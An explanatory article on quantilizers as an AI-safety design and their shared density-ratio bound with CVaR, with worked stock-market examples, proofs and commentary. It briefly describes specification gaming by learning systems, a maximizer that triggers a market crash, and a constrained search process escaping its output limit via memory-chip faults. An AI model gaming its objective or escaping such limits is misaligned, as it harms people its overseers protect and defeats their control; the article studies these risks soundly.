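# Quantilizer cost bounds and the density-ratio constraint they share with CVaR

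## What are quantilizers, density ratios and CVaR?

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that picks at random from the better actions open to it, instead of always taking the best one. The agent starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the mix of things a competent human might do. It keeps only the fraction that scores highest on its goal and draws an action at random from that fraction. The design is meant to limit the damage when the goal omits something the agent's operators care about.

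Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures financial risk as the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Investors and insurers use it to judge how bad a bad outcome is likely to be. A quantilizer is a rule for choosing actions, while CVaR is a number that describes a gamble, but both depend on the same limit on how far one probability distribution may depart from another. No action or outcome may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, where q is between 0 and 1.

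CVaR took its present form in finance and operations research around 2000, when Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a practical method for minimizing it. They note that similar measures had appeared earlier in stochastic programming, the branch of optimization that deals with uncertain data. Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Taylor described them in two forum posts, which GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* page dates to September 2015 and January 2016, and in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society.

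### Maximizers, imitators and the space between

Researchers often model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent takes the action with the highest average number across its possible outcomes. This is hard to fault if the function covers everything that matters, but it can go wrong if the function leaves something out. Taylor gives the example, repeated in MIRI's *New paper* announcement, of a maximizer that is meant to make money on the stock market and whose utility function counts only profit. If the most profitable plan happens to cause a market crash, the agent takes that plan, because the crash doesn't affect its score.

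*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several milder versions of the problem that have already occurred in simulations and games. A learning system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners got its best score by circling in one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. When researchers evolved simulated creatures for walking speed, the creatures grew large legs and fell over. In each case the score tracked the intended behavior well enough over ordinary attempts, but not for the unusual attempt that the search found.

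An agent could avoid all this by imitation. If it drew its actions from the trusted distribution and ignored the score, it would be about as safe as the people it copied, but no better at the task. MIRI describes a quantilizer with a human-like distribution as "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer". The parameter q controls how close the agent is to each. With q = 1, it samples from the whole distribution, which is pure imitation. With q = 0.1, it samples from the top 10% of actions. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximizer limited to actions that have some probability under the trusted distribution.

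MIRI also presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for any action that meets a set standard. An agent following the rule "earn at least this much" could still choose the most extreme action every time, or even build a maximizer to do the work. Quantilization is meant to address this by fixing the probability of each action as well as the standard, so a plan that is very rare in the trusted distribution stays fairly rare unless q is very small.

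The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design engineers could build as it stands. However, Carey trained approximate quantilizers on recorded human play in three simple simulated tasks.

### A worked example with five actions

The base distribution γ (gamma) is the trusted distribution over actions, and γ(a) is the probability it gives to action a. An action can be a whole plan or policy. The agent ranks actions by their proxy utility U(a), which is the expected utility under the function it has been given. The hidden cost c(a) is the harm from the action that the proxy leaves out. The agent does not know this cost, which is never negative unless stated otherwise. The true utility, U(a) − c(a), is what the operators would want the agent to pursue if they could write it down.

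Suppose the stock-market agent has five plans to choose from. The numbers below are invented, with profit and harm in the same arbitrary unit.

| Plan | γ | Proxy utility U | Hidden cost c | True utility U − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: set off a crash and profit from it | 0.01 | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| B: buy a few companies after long research | 0.09 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| C: buy a fund of technology shares | 0.20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
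| D: trade often on short-term price moves | 0.10 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| E: buy government bonds | 0.60 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A maximizer always takes plan A and ends with a true utility of −100. An imitator mostly buys bonds. Its proxy utility averages 8.2 and its hidden cost 2.6, which leaves an average true utility of 5.6.

Now take a quantilizer with q = 0.25. It goes down the ranking by U, collecting base probability until it has 0.25. Plans A and B come first and contribute 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, leaving 0.15 to collect. The next two plans, C and D, are tied at a proxy utility of 10 and together hold 0.30, twice the amount still needed, so the quantilizer takes half of each, 0.10 from C and 0.05 from D. It takes nothing from plan E. Dividing each collected amount by 0.25 gives probabilities that add up to 1.

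| Plan | γ | Amount kept | Probability under the 0.25-quantilizer | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 4 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 |
| E | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the density ratio, which is each plan's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the base distribution. (The name comes from the continuous case, where probability densities replace probabilities.) The chance of the crash has risen from 1% to 4%. No plan has a ratio above 4, which is 1/q. If γ gives an action zero probability, the quantilizer never takes it; any distribution that did would have an infinite density ratio there.

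The general rule follows the same steps. Let t be the proxy utility at which the running total reaches q, let m be the base probability of all actions that score strictly above t, and let s be the base probability of all actions that score exactly t. Writing Q(a) for the probability that the q-quantilizer takes action a,

- Q(a) = γ(a)/q if U(a) is above t,
- Q(a) = (γ(a)/q) × (q − m)/s if U(a) equals t,
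- Q(a) = 0 if U(a) is below t.

In the example t = 10, m = 0.10 and s = 0.30, so the factor (q − m)/s is one half.

Published definitions differ on the middle line. The rule used here, which shares the leftover probability among tied actions in proportion to γ, is the one in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Carey puts tied actions in an arbitrary order and gives the leftover to whichever one falls on the threshold. If C ranked above D, C would get all of the remaining 0.60 probability and D none. If D ranked first, D would get 0.40 and C 0.20. Average proxy utility is 17.2 in all three cases because the tied plans score the same. But plans with equal scores can cause different amounts of harm, and the average hidden cost is 8.6 with C first, 9.2 under the proportional rule and 9.8 with D first. Every density ratio stays at or below 4 in all three cases.

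With the proportional rule, the quantilizer's average true utility is 17.2 − 9.2 = 8.0, compared with 5.6 for the imitator and −100 for the maximizer. This ordering depends on the numbers chosen. If the crash reduced true utility by 2,000 instead of 200, the quantilizer's 4% chance of crashing would lower its average to −64, below the imitator's −12.4.

### Conditional value at risk

CVaR is calculated from a model of what might happen, called the nominal distribution, and a loss for each outcome. At level q, CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction q of outcomes.

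Suppose a portfolio has a 5% chance of losing 100, a 10% chance of losing 40 and an 85% chance of gaining 10. Its CVaR at q = 0.10 is the average loss over the worst 10% of the probability. That 10% consists of the full 5% chance of losing 100 and half of the 10% chance of losing 40, so the CVaR is (0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 40)/0.10 = 70.

An older measure, value at risk (VaR), gives only the loss at which the bad tail begins. For this portfolio, VaR at the same level is 40, meaning there is a 90% probability that the loss will be no greater than 40. *Expected Shortfall*, which uses that term for CVaR, describes VaR as the smallest loss in the worst cases and CVaR as the average loss in those cases. If the portfolio's largest loss grew from 100 to 1,000, VaR would stay at 40 while CVaR would rise from 70 to 520.

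CVaR matches a quantilizer at the extremes. At q = 1 it is the ordinary average loss, here 0.5, and as q falls towards 0 it becomes the worst loss the model allows, here 100. When a lump of probability sits on the threshold, as it does here at the loss of 40, CVaR counts only the part it needs, just as a quantilizer does with plans C and D. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, the abstract of a talk, says that CVaR "splits the atom" of probability there. For CVaR, though, it makes no difference which of several equal losses falls inside the tail, since the average is the same. Rockafellar and Uryasev at first assumed that losses vary continuously, which rules out such lumps, and left the harder case to a later paper. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers that case, which matters in practice because many financial models use a finite list of scenarios.

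The level of CVaR is labelled differently in different texts. Rockafellar and Uryasev use a confidence level β, usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, so their 0.95-CVaR is the average of the worst 5%. *Expected Shortfall* uses the size of the tail instead. Here q is the size of the tail for both quantilizers and CVaR, so a smaller q means a more extreme selection. A quantilizer selects from the tail of actions with the highest proxy utility, while CVaR averages over the tail of outcomes with the largest loss.

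The density ratio links quantilizers to CVaR. The ratio-bounded set is the set of all distributions whose density ratio to γ is at most 1/q everywhere, and a q-quantilizer always belongs to it. CVaR, defined as a tail average, also equals the largest average loss that any distribution in the corresponding set around the nominal distribution can produce.

### The 1/q bound

Taylor's main guarantee concerns the hidden cost. For every cost function that is never negative,

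average hidden cost under a q-quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average hidden cost under γ.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore costs at most 10 times as much, on average, as drawing an action from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. In the stock-market example, where the base distribution's average hidden cost is 2.6, the figures for several values of q are these:

| q | Average proxy utility | Average hidden cost | Limit set by the bound |
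|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitator) | 8.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 17.2 | 9.2 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 20 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 | 260 |

At q = 0.5 the cost exactly reaches the limit, because the quantilizer reduces the probability of only one plan, buying bonds, which is harmless. At q = 0.01 the crash makes up the entire top 1%, so the quantilizer is already a maximizer. The bound still holds, but it is too loose to rule out a disaster. All of these limits apply even if the agent knows nothing about the hidden cost. The proof uses only the cap of 1/q on the density ratio and the assumption that no hidden cost is negative.

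## Why is a quantilizer's expected cost at most 1/q times that of its base distribution?

The cost bound follows from the cap on the density ratio, because an action that is at most 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution adds at most 1/q times as much to the average hidden cost. Taylor also proved the converse, that an agent can meet the cost bound for every possible hidden cost only if it keeps every density ratio to at most 1/q. Among agents that do so, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy utility.

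### Adding up the cost of each action

The cap comes straight from the definition of Q(a), and only actions that score exactly at the threshold t need checking. Their probability is γ(a)/q multiplied by (q − m)/s, and that factor is at most 1, because m + s, the base probability of everything scoring t or more, is at least q. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Carey proves the same inequality for the version that gives all the leftover probability to one of the tied actions.

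An average hidden cost is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its cost. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) keeps its direction, because c(a) is never negative. Adding up over all actions (Σ stands for this sum) then gives the bound:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

For the stock-market agent with q = 0.25, the sums look like this:

| Plan | Base distribution's cost, γ × c | Limit, 4 × γ × c | Quantilizer's cost, Q × c |
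|---|---|---|---|
| A: crash | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| B: research | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: technology fund | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| D: frequent trading | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| E: bonds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.6 | 10.4 | 9.2 |

Plan A reaches its limit. Plans C and D stay below theirs because the quantilizer discards half of their base probability, which accounts for the whole gap of 1.2 between the cost limit and the actual cost.

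The proof doesn't depend on how the proxy utility ranks the actions, so errors in the proxy can't break the bound, however large they are. An agent that sampled from the lowest-scoring quarter of the base distribution would have the same limit of 10.4. The proof does require every cost c(a) to be nonnegative, because multiplying by a negative c(a) would reverse the inequality for that action.

Carey states the result as a lower bound on true utility. If the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's average true utility is at least its average proxy utility minus k/q. In the example, k = 2.6, so the bound is 17.2 − 10.4 = 6.8, and the quantilizer's actual average true utility is 8.0.

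### The base distribution already contains the quantilizer

A different proof starts from a way to build a quantilizer. One commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, suggests training a model that seems safe, such as an imitator of humans, and using samples from it to estimate the score that marks the chosen percentile. The system then draws actions from the model until one scores above that mark. This procedure is called rejection sampling. Each draw has probability q of passing the filter, and the draws that pass follow the quantilizer's distribution. (If several actions tie at the threshold, the filter has to pass each of them with probability (q − m)/s.)

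A single draw from γ is therefore a quantilizer's draw with probability q, and a draw from the rejected remainder with probability 1 − q. If R is the distribution of rejected actions, then

γ(a) = q × Q(a) + (1 − q) × R(a).

Average costs combine in the same proportions, so the base distribution's average cost is q times the quantilizer's plus (1 − q) times the remainder's. Since the remainder's average cost can't be negative, the base distribution's is at least q times the quantilizer's, and dividing by q gives the bound again.

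In the example, the rejected remainder consists of bonds with probability 0.80, the technology fund with probability 0.133 and frequent trading with probability 0.067. Its average hidden cost is 0.4. Recombining the parts gives 0.25 × 9.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 2.6, the base distribution's cost.

About one time in four, a person who acts according to γ does what the 0.25-quantilizer would do. If the quantilizer were disastrous on average, the person would already be causing at least a quarter of that harm on average. The same reasoning applies to every distribution in the ratio-bounded set, because a distribution belongs to the set exactly when it can make up a share q of γ.

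### Why the cap is necessary

Suppose an agent draws its actions from some distribution P, and its operators want the 1/q bound to hold for every non-negative cost function. Taylor's converse shows that P must then belong to the ratio-bounded set. The proof assumes that P gives some action a\* more probability than the cap permits, so that P(a\*) > γ(a\*)/q, and then finds a cost function for which the bound fails. It makes a\* the only harmful action, with a cost of 1/γ(a\*):

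- Under γ, the average hidden cost is γ(a\*) × 1/γ(a\*) = 1.
- Under P, the average hidden cost is P(a\*)/γ(a\*), which is more than 1/q.

So P violates the bound for this cost function. An agent that satisfies the bound for every cost function must have P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a. Together with the earlier proofs, this shows that the two conditions are equivalent.

An agent that doesn't know which plans are harmful has to keep every density ratio within the cap to be sure of the bound, even though this can rule out choices that are better under the real costs. Under those costs, an agent that took plan B half the time and plan C the other half would have an average hidden cost of only 0.5 and an average true utility of 14.5, compared with the quantilizer's 8.0. But plan B's density ratio would be 0.50/0.09, or about 5.6, which is above the cap of 4. If plan B were instead the only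 harmful plan, with a hidden cost of 100, the average cost would be 9 for the base distribution and 50 for this agent. The 0.25-quantilizer's average cost would be 36, exactly four times the base distribution's.

If the agent sometimes takes an action that γ never takes, no finite multiple of γ's expected cost bounds the agent's, because a cost on that action alone gives γ an expected cost of zero and the agent a positive one. Carey applies this to methods that choose a single action by maximizing a weighted sum of a proxy score and an imitation score. When actions vary continuously, any one action has zero probability under γ, so an agent that always picks one action has no limit on its expected loss. This can happen even if the chosen action closely resembles what a human would do, because the cost function can assign different costs to nearly identical actions.

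### Getting the most proxy utility under the cap

Many distributions satisfy the cap, including the base distribution itself, but none has a higher average proxy utility than the quantilizer. MIRI describes the quantilizer as optimal among strategies that are low-cost in this sense.

The agent can assign each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q, and the probabilities must sum to 1. It gets the highest average score by assigning as much probability as allowed to the best action, then to the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

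To prove this, let P be any other distribution in the ratio-bounded set. The probabilities under Q and P both add up to 1, so subtracting the threshold t from every score leaves the difference between their averages unchanged:

average U under Q − average U under P = Σ (Q(a) − P(a)) × (U(a) − t).

No term in this sum is negative. For an action that scores above t, Q(a) is at the cap, so P(a) can't exceed it and neither factor is negative. For an action that scores below t, Q(a) is zero, so the first factor is zero or negative and the second is negative, which makes their product zero or positive. An action that scores exactly t adds nothing. The quantilizer's average is therefore at least as high as P's.

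As a check, we can compare the quantilizer with an agent that avoids the crash by choosing plan B with probability 0.36 and plan C with probability 0.64. This agent's density ratios are within the cap of 4, and its average proxy utility is 13.6, while the quantilizer's is 17.2. The difference of 3.6 is the quantilizer's 0.04 probability of choosing plan A times the 90 points by which plan A's proxy utility exceeds the threshold.

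However, this agent's average true utility is about 13.0, compared with the quantilizer's 8.0. The theorem concerns proxy utility under a limit on the worst-case cost, and it doesn't guarantee that the quantilizer is the best choice for any particular hidden cost. This difference is the basis for a suggestion in the comments on *explained simply quantilizers* to sample from the 85th to the 95th percentile of actions instead of the top 10%, in case the very best-scoring actions are the dangerous ones. That band also contains a tenth of the base distribution, so it has the same cap of 10 and the same cost bound, but a lower average proxy utility. The trade makes sense only if there is reason to think that harm is concentrated at the very top. Another commenter doubts that it would help much in practice, because they expect the lower band to contain bad actions too.

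Another comment in that discussion calls the optimality theorem the important part of the work on quantilizers, since other training methods also keep a system close to a trusted policy. On this reading, designers who want to limit the worst case can't improve on quantilization if they know only that the trusted policy has a limited expected cost. An imitator also keeps to the cost bound for every possible goal, so a different commenter's claim that only a quantilizer can do this is too strong.

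Carey's version of the theorem also applies to strategies that were not designed to cap the density ratio. Let 1/q be the largest density ratio of a strategy that only takes actions with nonzero base probability. If the action with that ratio accounts for all of the base distribution's average cost k, the strategy's average cost is k/q. A q-quantilizer's average cost is never more than k/q, and its average proxy utility is at least as high as the strategy's. For example, the agent that splits its choices between plans B and C has a largest ratio of about 5.6, which corresponds to q = 0.18. Its average proxy utility is 15, while a 0.18-quantilizer reaches 20 with the same limit on average cost.

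### From costs to probabilities

The bound on costs is also a bound on probabilities. If the hidden cost is 1 when some event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the expected cost is the event's probability. An event with probability p under the base distribution therefore has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer. If the event depends partly on chance, c(a) can be the probability that action a brings it about. The argument assumes that an action has the same effects whether a person or a machine takes it.

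MIRI gives the example of an AI system meant to reduce cancer rates, which could do so by making some other fatal illness more common. Suppose 1 in 100,000 plans drawn from the base distribution would have this effect. A 0.01-quantilizer would then choose such a plan with probability at most 1 in 1,000, even if the proxy ranked those plans above all others. With q = 0.1, the limit would be 1 in 10,000. Once q is as small as the base probability of these plans, the limit reaches 1 and gives no protection.

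The cap applies to good events too. If one plan in a million from the base distribution would lead to a cure, a 0.01-quantilizer finds a cure with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying generative model (a model trained to produce outputs like those in its training data) to the extent that it is more powerful. This is true of the upper bounds, since the factor of 1/q applies to both successes and disasters, but the actual probabilities need not rise together. An event's probability rises by the full factor only if all the actions that lead to it score in the top fraction q, so a proxy that ranks useful plans highly and harmful ones poorly would make success more likely and harm less likely. Success and harm both become more likely when harmful plans also score well, as the crash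 does in the stock-market example.

### Selection measured in bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Each bit halves the possibilities, so narrowing them to a fraction q takes log2(1/q) bits. That is 2 bits for q = 0.25, about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 10 bits for q = 1/1,024.

On this scale, the probability bound becomes a subtraction. An event with probability p is log2(1/p) bits unlikely, and a quantilizer can reduce that by at most log2(1/q) bits. The 1-in-100,000 event is about 16.6 bits unlikely, so a reduction of at most 6.6 bits leaves at least 10, or a probability of at most about 1 in 1,000. With 10 bits of selection, a plan that is 50 bits unlikely under the base distribution is still at least 40 bits unlikely under the quantilizer, or at most about 1 in a trillion.

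One critic used this way of counting to argue that a quantilizer is a maximizer restricted to strategies with short descriptions. The critic takes random strategies as the base distribution, encoded so that a strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of about 2^−n. The best strategy with an n-bit description then makes up about 2^−n of the distribution. A quantilizer with q = 2^−n picks only strategies that score at least as well as that one, so it matches or beats a maximizer limited to n-bit descriptions.

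The maximizer can also match the quantilizer. A short, fixed pseudo-random generator can produce a long list of strategies that resemble draws from the base distribution. About one in every 2^n is in the top 2^−n, so one almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 2^n entries. Its position takes about n bits to write down, so "carry out the strategy at this position" is a short description of it. The two kinds of agent perform equally well, apart from a fixed number of extra bits. The critic concluded that quantilizers had failed, because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and generally found this unsatisfactory.

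But the equivalence depends on the base distribution. A short, dangerous program is fairly likely among random programs but may be extremely unlikely among things that people do, however short its description is. A commenter illustrated the difference with a humanoid robot that is supposed to make coffee. Almost all random motor commands would leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands would need a very small q to be useful, and the cap would then rule out very little. If people instead steered the robot with a joystick and succeeded about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts would make coffee more reliably than they do, using only 2 bits of selection.

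The commenter likened this quantilizer to a human imitator whose random choices are set by a superintelligent system that can output only 2 bits. Two bits are too few to describe a plan to seize power, and they can select one only if human attempts already include such plans fairly often. But the comparison covers only behavior, and the internal workings could differ. A powerful search process confined to a 2-bit output might find another way to affect the world, such as exploiting faults in its own memory chips. The objection therefore works against quantilizers over random programs, but much less well against those whose base distribution people have good reason to trust.

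### Protection against every cost function

The guarantee covers every non-negative cost function, including ones that no computer could evaluate in practice. An early commenter on Taylor's first forum post questioned whether an AI system could learn to meet such a broad requirement. In general, no efficient algorithm seems to exist for sampling from the top fraction of a large space of actions. Ordinary training also needs a measurable objective, and designers can't measure an agent's worst result over all possible cost functions.

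The commenter suggested protecting only against cost functions that a machine could compute efficiently and learn. Designers could then train the agent alongside a second system. The second system would learn a cost function that assigns high cost to actions the agent takes much more often than the base distribution does, while the agent would learn to keep that cost low. The commenter thought this could be tested almost immediately and looked close to existing methods for learning from demonstrations.

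A reply pointed out that sampling is enough when q isn't too small. Rejection sampling needs about 1/q draws for each action it accepts, or 100 draws at q = 0.01 and about a billion at q = 2⁻³⁰ (30 bits of selection). The commenter had the second case in mind, where the system has to search for a good action because sampling one would take too many draws.

The same reply proposed a betting game, in which a second system bets on whether an action came from the agent or from the base distribution. Suppose each source supplies half of the actions, and the bettor stakes an amount c(a) on action a. The bettor wins the stake if the agent produced the action and loses 1/q times the stake if the base distribution did. The average gain is then half of

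Σ P(a)c(a) − (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a),

which can't be positive if the agent respects the cap. A bettor that makes a profit on average has therefore found a violation. The original commenter noted that this amounts to the same proposal, with the bettor's strategy serving as the learnable cost function.

Either approach weakens the guarantee. Taylor's converse relies on a cost function that can single out one action, which a trained system may be unable to do. If a harmful plan looks just like many harmless ones, the agent could take it far more than 1/q times as often as under the base distribution, and no learned cost function would detect the change. The guarantee would then cover only harms that the trained system can recognize.

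Even where sampling is feasible, the computation required and the lost performance may deter developers. Jermyn thinks quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also predicts a significant loss of performance, because the method restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and doesn't expect the safety benefit to be worth it. The optimality theorem doesn't answer these objections, because it only compares strategies for designers who know nothing about where the hidden costs lie. Designers who do know something can restrict the agent where harm is likely and let it optimize freely elsewhere.

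## How does the same set of distributions define CVaR?

CVaR can also be defined as the largest average loss under any distribution whose density ratio to the nominal distribution is at most 1/q. A quantilizer's distribution meets the same condition relative to γ, so its average hidden cost can't exceed the CVaR of the hidden cost under γ. This limit is never looser than the 1/q bound and is sometimes much tighter.

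### The worst distribution within the cap

Let N(x) be the nominal probability of outcome x, and L(x) the loss if it happens. Then

CVaR at level q = the largest value of Σ P(x)L(x),

where P can be any distribution with P(x) ≤ N(x)/q for every outcome. Mathematicians call this the dual formula for CVaR.

An adversary who wants the highest average loss, and can change the probabilities within the cap, would raise the worst outcome to 1/q times its nominal probability, then do the same with the next worst, and stop when the new probabilities add up to 1. The new distribution then covers exactly the worst fraction q of the nominal distribution, and the average loss over that fraction is the CVaR. No other distribution within the cap has a higher average loss, by the same proof that showed that none beats a quantilizer on proxy utility, with L in place of U.

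The portfolio from the first section had a 5% chance of losing 100, a 10% chance of losing 40 and an 85% chance of gaining 10. At q = 0.10 the cap is 10, so the adversary raises the probability of losing 100 from 0.05 to 0.50. The cap would allow the probability of losing 40 to rise from 0.10 to 1, but only 0.50 is left. The average loss becomes 0.50 × 100 + 0.50 × 40 = 70, which matches the tail average.

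Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the dual formula to train agents in physics simulations. They write it in terms of density ratios, which are weights that multiply the nominal probabilities, lie between 0 and 1/q and average 1. Their adversary is a generative model that produces complete runs of a task. They steer it towards runs in which the agent earns little, and train the agent on them. When they changed the physics of the simulation, the resulting agents did better than agents trained with existing robust methods.

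This is a case of distributionally robust optimization, in which a decision maker picks the decision whose worst average cost across a set of distributions is lowest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) illustrates the need for it with inventory management. A business rarely sees very high demand, so its records contain few examples, but running short at such a time can be extremely costly. The paper shows that CVaR minimization is a special case of its own version of the method.

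### Groups that make up at least a share q

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) describes the ratio-bounded set in terms of subpopulations. A distribution belongs to the set exactly when it can make up a share q of the whole population. The rejection-sampling proof used the same idea.

If a group makes up at least a fraction q of a population, no outcome can be more than 1/q times as likely in the group as in the whole population. Conversely, if P respects this cap, then N(x) − q × P(x) is never negative, so the remainder can serve as the rest of the population.

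CVaR is therefore the average loss of the worst-off group that makes up at least a share q of the population. If a medical model makes predictions for 1,000 patients, its CVaR at q = 0.05 is the average error for the 50 patients it predicts worst. A low CVaR means that the average error is low for every group of 50 or more, without anyone having to list the groups. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, see this as useful where privacy concerns prevent designers from recording group membership. The drawback is that CVaR is pessimistic, since the 50 worst-predicted patients may have nothing in common and have large errors only by chance.

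Duchi and Namkoong show how minimizing CVaR changes a simple estimate. Suppose 90% of a population has measurements centred on 0 and 10% has measurements centred on 10, and a statistician must describe everyone with one number. Minimizing the average squared error gives 1, the population mean. Minimizing the CVaR of the squared error gives more weight to the minority as q falls, and the estimate approaches 5, midway between the two groups.

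For a quantilizer, the population is the set of actions the trusted source might take. Given 1,000 recorded human attempts at a task and q = 0.1, a quantilizer picks one of the 100 highest-scoring attempts at random and repeats it. The CVaR of the hidden cost is the average cost of the 100 most harmful attempts, which might be the same 100 or a completely different set.

The groups here must be groups of actions, because an agent can choose its actions but can't control chance. Suppose every available action carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs 100. Each action then has an expected cost of 1, so a 0.01-quantilizer also has an expected cost of 1, whatever its proxy. But the worst 1% of outcomes are all accidents, with an average cost of 100. The CVaR that limits a quantilizer's cost is therefore calculated from c(a), the expected cost of each action.

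Duchi and colleagues show how much this choice can matter in a small prediction problem. In their generated data, 85% of the points lay on the right with a lot of random noise, and 15% lay on the left with none. An ordinary fit had an average error of 1 on the left and about 0.8 on the right. An adversary free to pick any individual points mostly picked noisy ones on the right, where no model could have done well. When the adversary could only use the expected error at each position, the method found a line that suited both sides.

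### Proxy utility in place of loss

Replacing the loss in the dual formula with proxy utility U gives the problem the quantilizer solves, which is to find the distribution in the ratio-bounded set with the highest average U. The quantilizer's average U is therefore the average of the highest fraction q of U values under γ. This is the CVaR of U, with high U treated as a large loss. For the stock-market agent at q = 0.25, it is the 17.2 found earlier.

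*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a quantilizer with the weights that the adversary would choose if it ranked actions by U instead of by harm.

Foffano and colleagues steer their generator towards bad runs, but it could likewise be steered towards good ones. If it sampled exactly from the highest-scoring fraction q of runs, and the agent controlled everything that happened in a run, it would be a quantilizer. If chance also played a part, the generator would select for good luck, which the agent can't control, as well as for good actions.

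### Where the quantilizer's cost falls

Combining the dual formula with the cost bound gives a chain of inequalities:

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ CVaR of c under γ ≤ (1/q) × average cost under γ.

The quantilizer's average cost can't exceed the CVaR, because the CVaR is the highest average cost in a set that contains the quantilizer. The CVaR can't exceed 1/q times the average cost under γ, because that limit applies to every distribution in the set, including the one with the highest average cost. As before, this second bound requires every cost to be non-negative.

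In the stock-market example with q = 0.25, the costliest quarter of the base distribution consists of all of plan A (the crash), all of plan D (frequent trading) and a probability mass of 0.14 from plan C (the technology fund). The CVaR is (0.01 × 200 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.14 × 1)/0.25 = 10.16, so the chain of inequalities is 9.2 ≤ 10.16 ≤ 10.4.

The quantilizer's cost equals the CVaR when the actions it keeps are also the costliest fraction q. That isn't the case here, because plan B scores well and is harmless. The CVaR equals the 1/q limit when the costly actions have a total base probability of at most q, since the costliest fraction q then contains all the harm. Plans A, C and D have a total probability of 0.31, which is more than 0.25, so 0.06 of plan C's probability, with a cost of 1, falls outside the costliest fraction. Dividing 0.06 by 0.25 gives 0.24, the difference between the CVaR of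 10.16 and the limit of 10.4.

The gap can be much larger when serious harm is rare and q is small. Suppose that under γ an action has no hidden cost with probability 0.98, a cost of 10 with probability 0.015 and a cost of 100 with probability 0.005. The average cost is 0.65.

| q | Quantilizer's cost if U and c are independent | CVaR of c | Average cost divided by q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
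| 0.01 | 0.65 | 55 | 65 |
| 0.001 | 0.65 | 100 | 650 |

At q = 0.1, the costliest 10% of actions include all the costly ones, so the last two columns agree. At q = 0.01, the tail contains all the actions that cost 100 but only a third of those that cost 10, so the CVaR is (0.005 × 100 + 0.005 × 10)/0.01 = 55. At q = 0.001, everything in the tail costs 100, so the CVaR is 100 and can't go any higher, but the 1/q limit is 650, more than any action costs.

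If U and c are independent under γ, the top-scoring actions have the same mix of costs as the rest, so the expected cost stays at 0.65 for every q. If the costly actions all have the lowest scores, a quantilizer with any of these values of q avoids them completely, and the expected cost is 0. At q = 0.01, the expected cost can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 55, depending on how the proxy ranks the costly actions.

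Using CVaR requires more information than using the 1/q limit. If designers know only the average cost, all of it might come from a fraction q of actions or less, in which case the two limits are equal. If they also know that no action has a cost above 100, they can replace the 650 with 100.

Estimating the tail from data is harder. In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) use a formula that minimizes over a loss threshold to bound the error in a CVaR estimated from samples. The bound shrinks with more samples but is proportional to 1/q. They also show that when extreme losses are common enough, a single observation can change which decision appears to have the lowest CVaR, even if one decision is actually clearly better.

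The simpler limit has the same problem, because dividing an estimated average by q also multiplies its error by 1/q. A sample of 100 actions from the example above has a 61% chance of including none of the actions that cost 100. The estimates of both the average and the CVaR would then be far too low.

### Who picks the distribution

CVaR and quantilization use the set for different purposes:

| | CVaR | Quantilizer |
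|---|---|---|
| The distributions cover | Outcomes | Actions |
| Who picks one | An imagined adversary | The agent |
| What the choice maximizes | Loss | Proxy utility |
| What designers must assume | The real distribution is in the set | The average hidden cost under γ is small |

The adversary in a CVaR calculation represents the possibility that the nominal model is wrong, but the real probabilities may exceed the cap. At q = 0.5, the portfolio's CVaR is 11, and the cap allows the chance of losing 100 to double from 5% to 10%. If the real chance is 20%, with a 10% chance of losing 40 and a 70% chance of gaining 10, the average loss is 17, which is more than an investor who had prepared for an average loss of 11 could cover.

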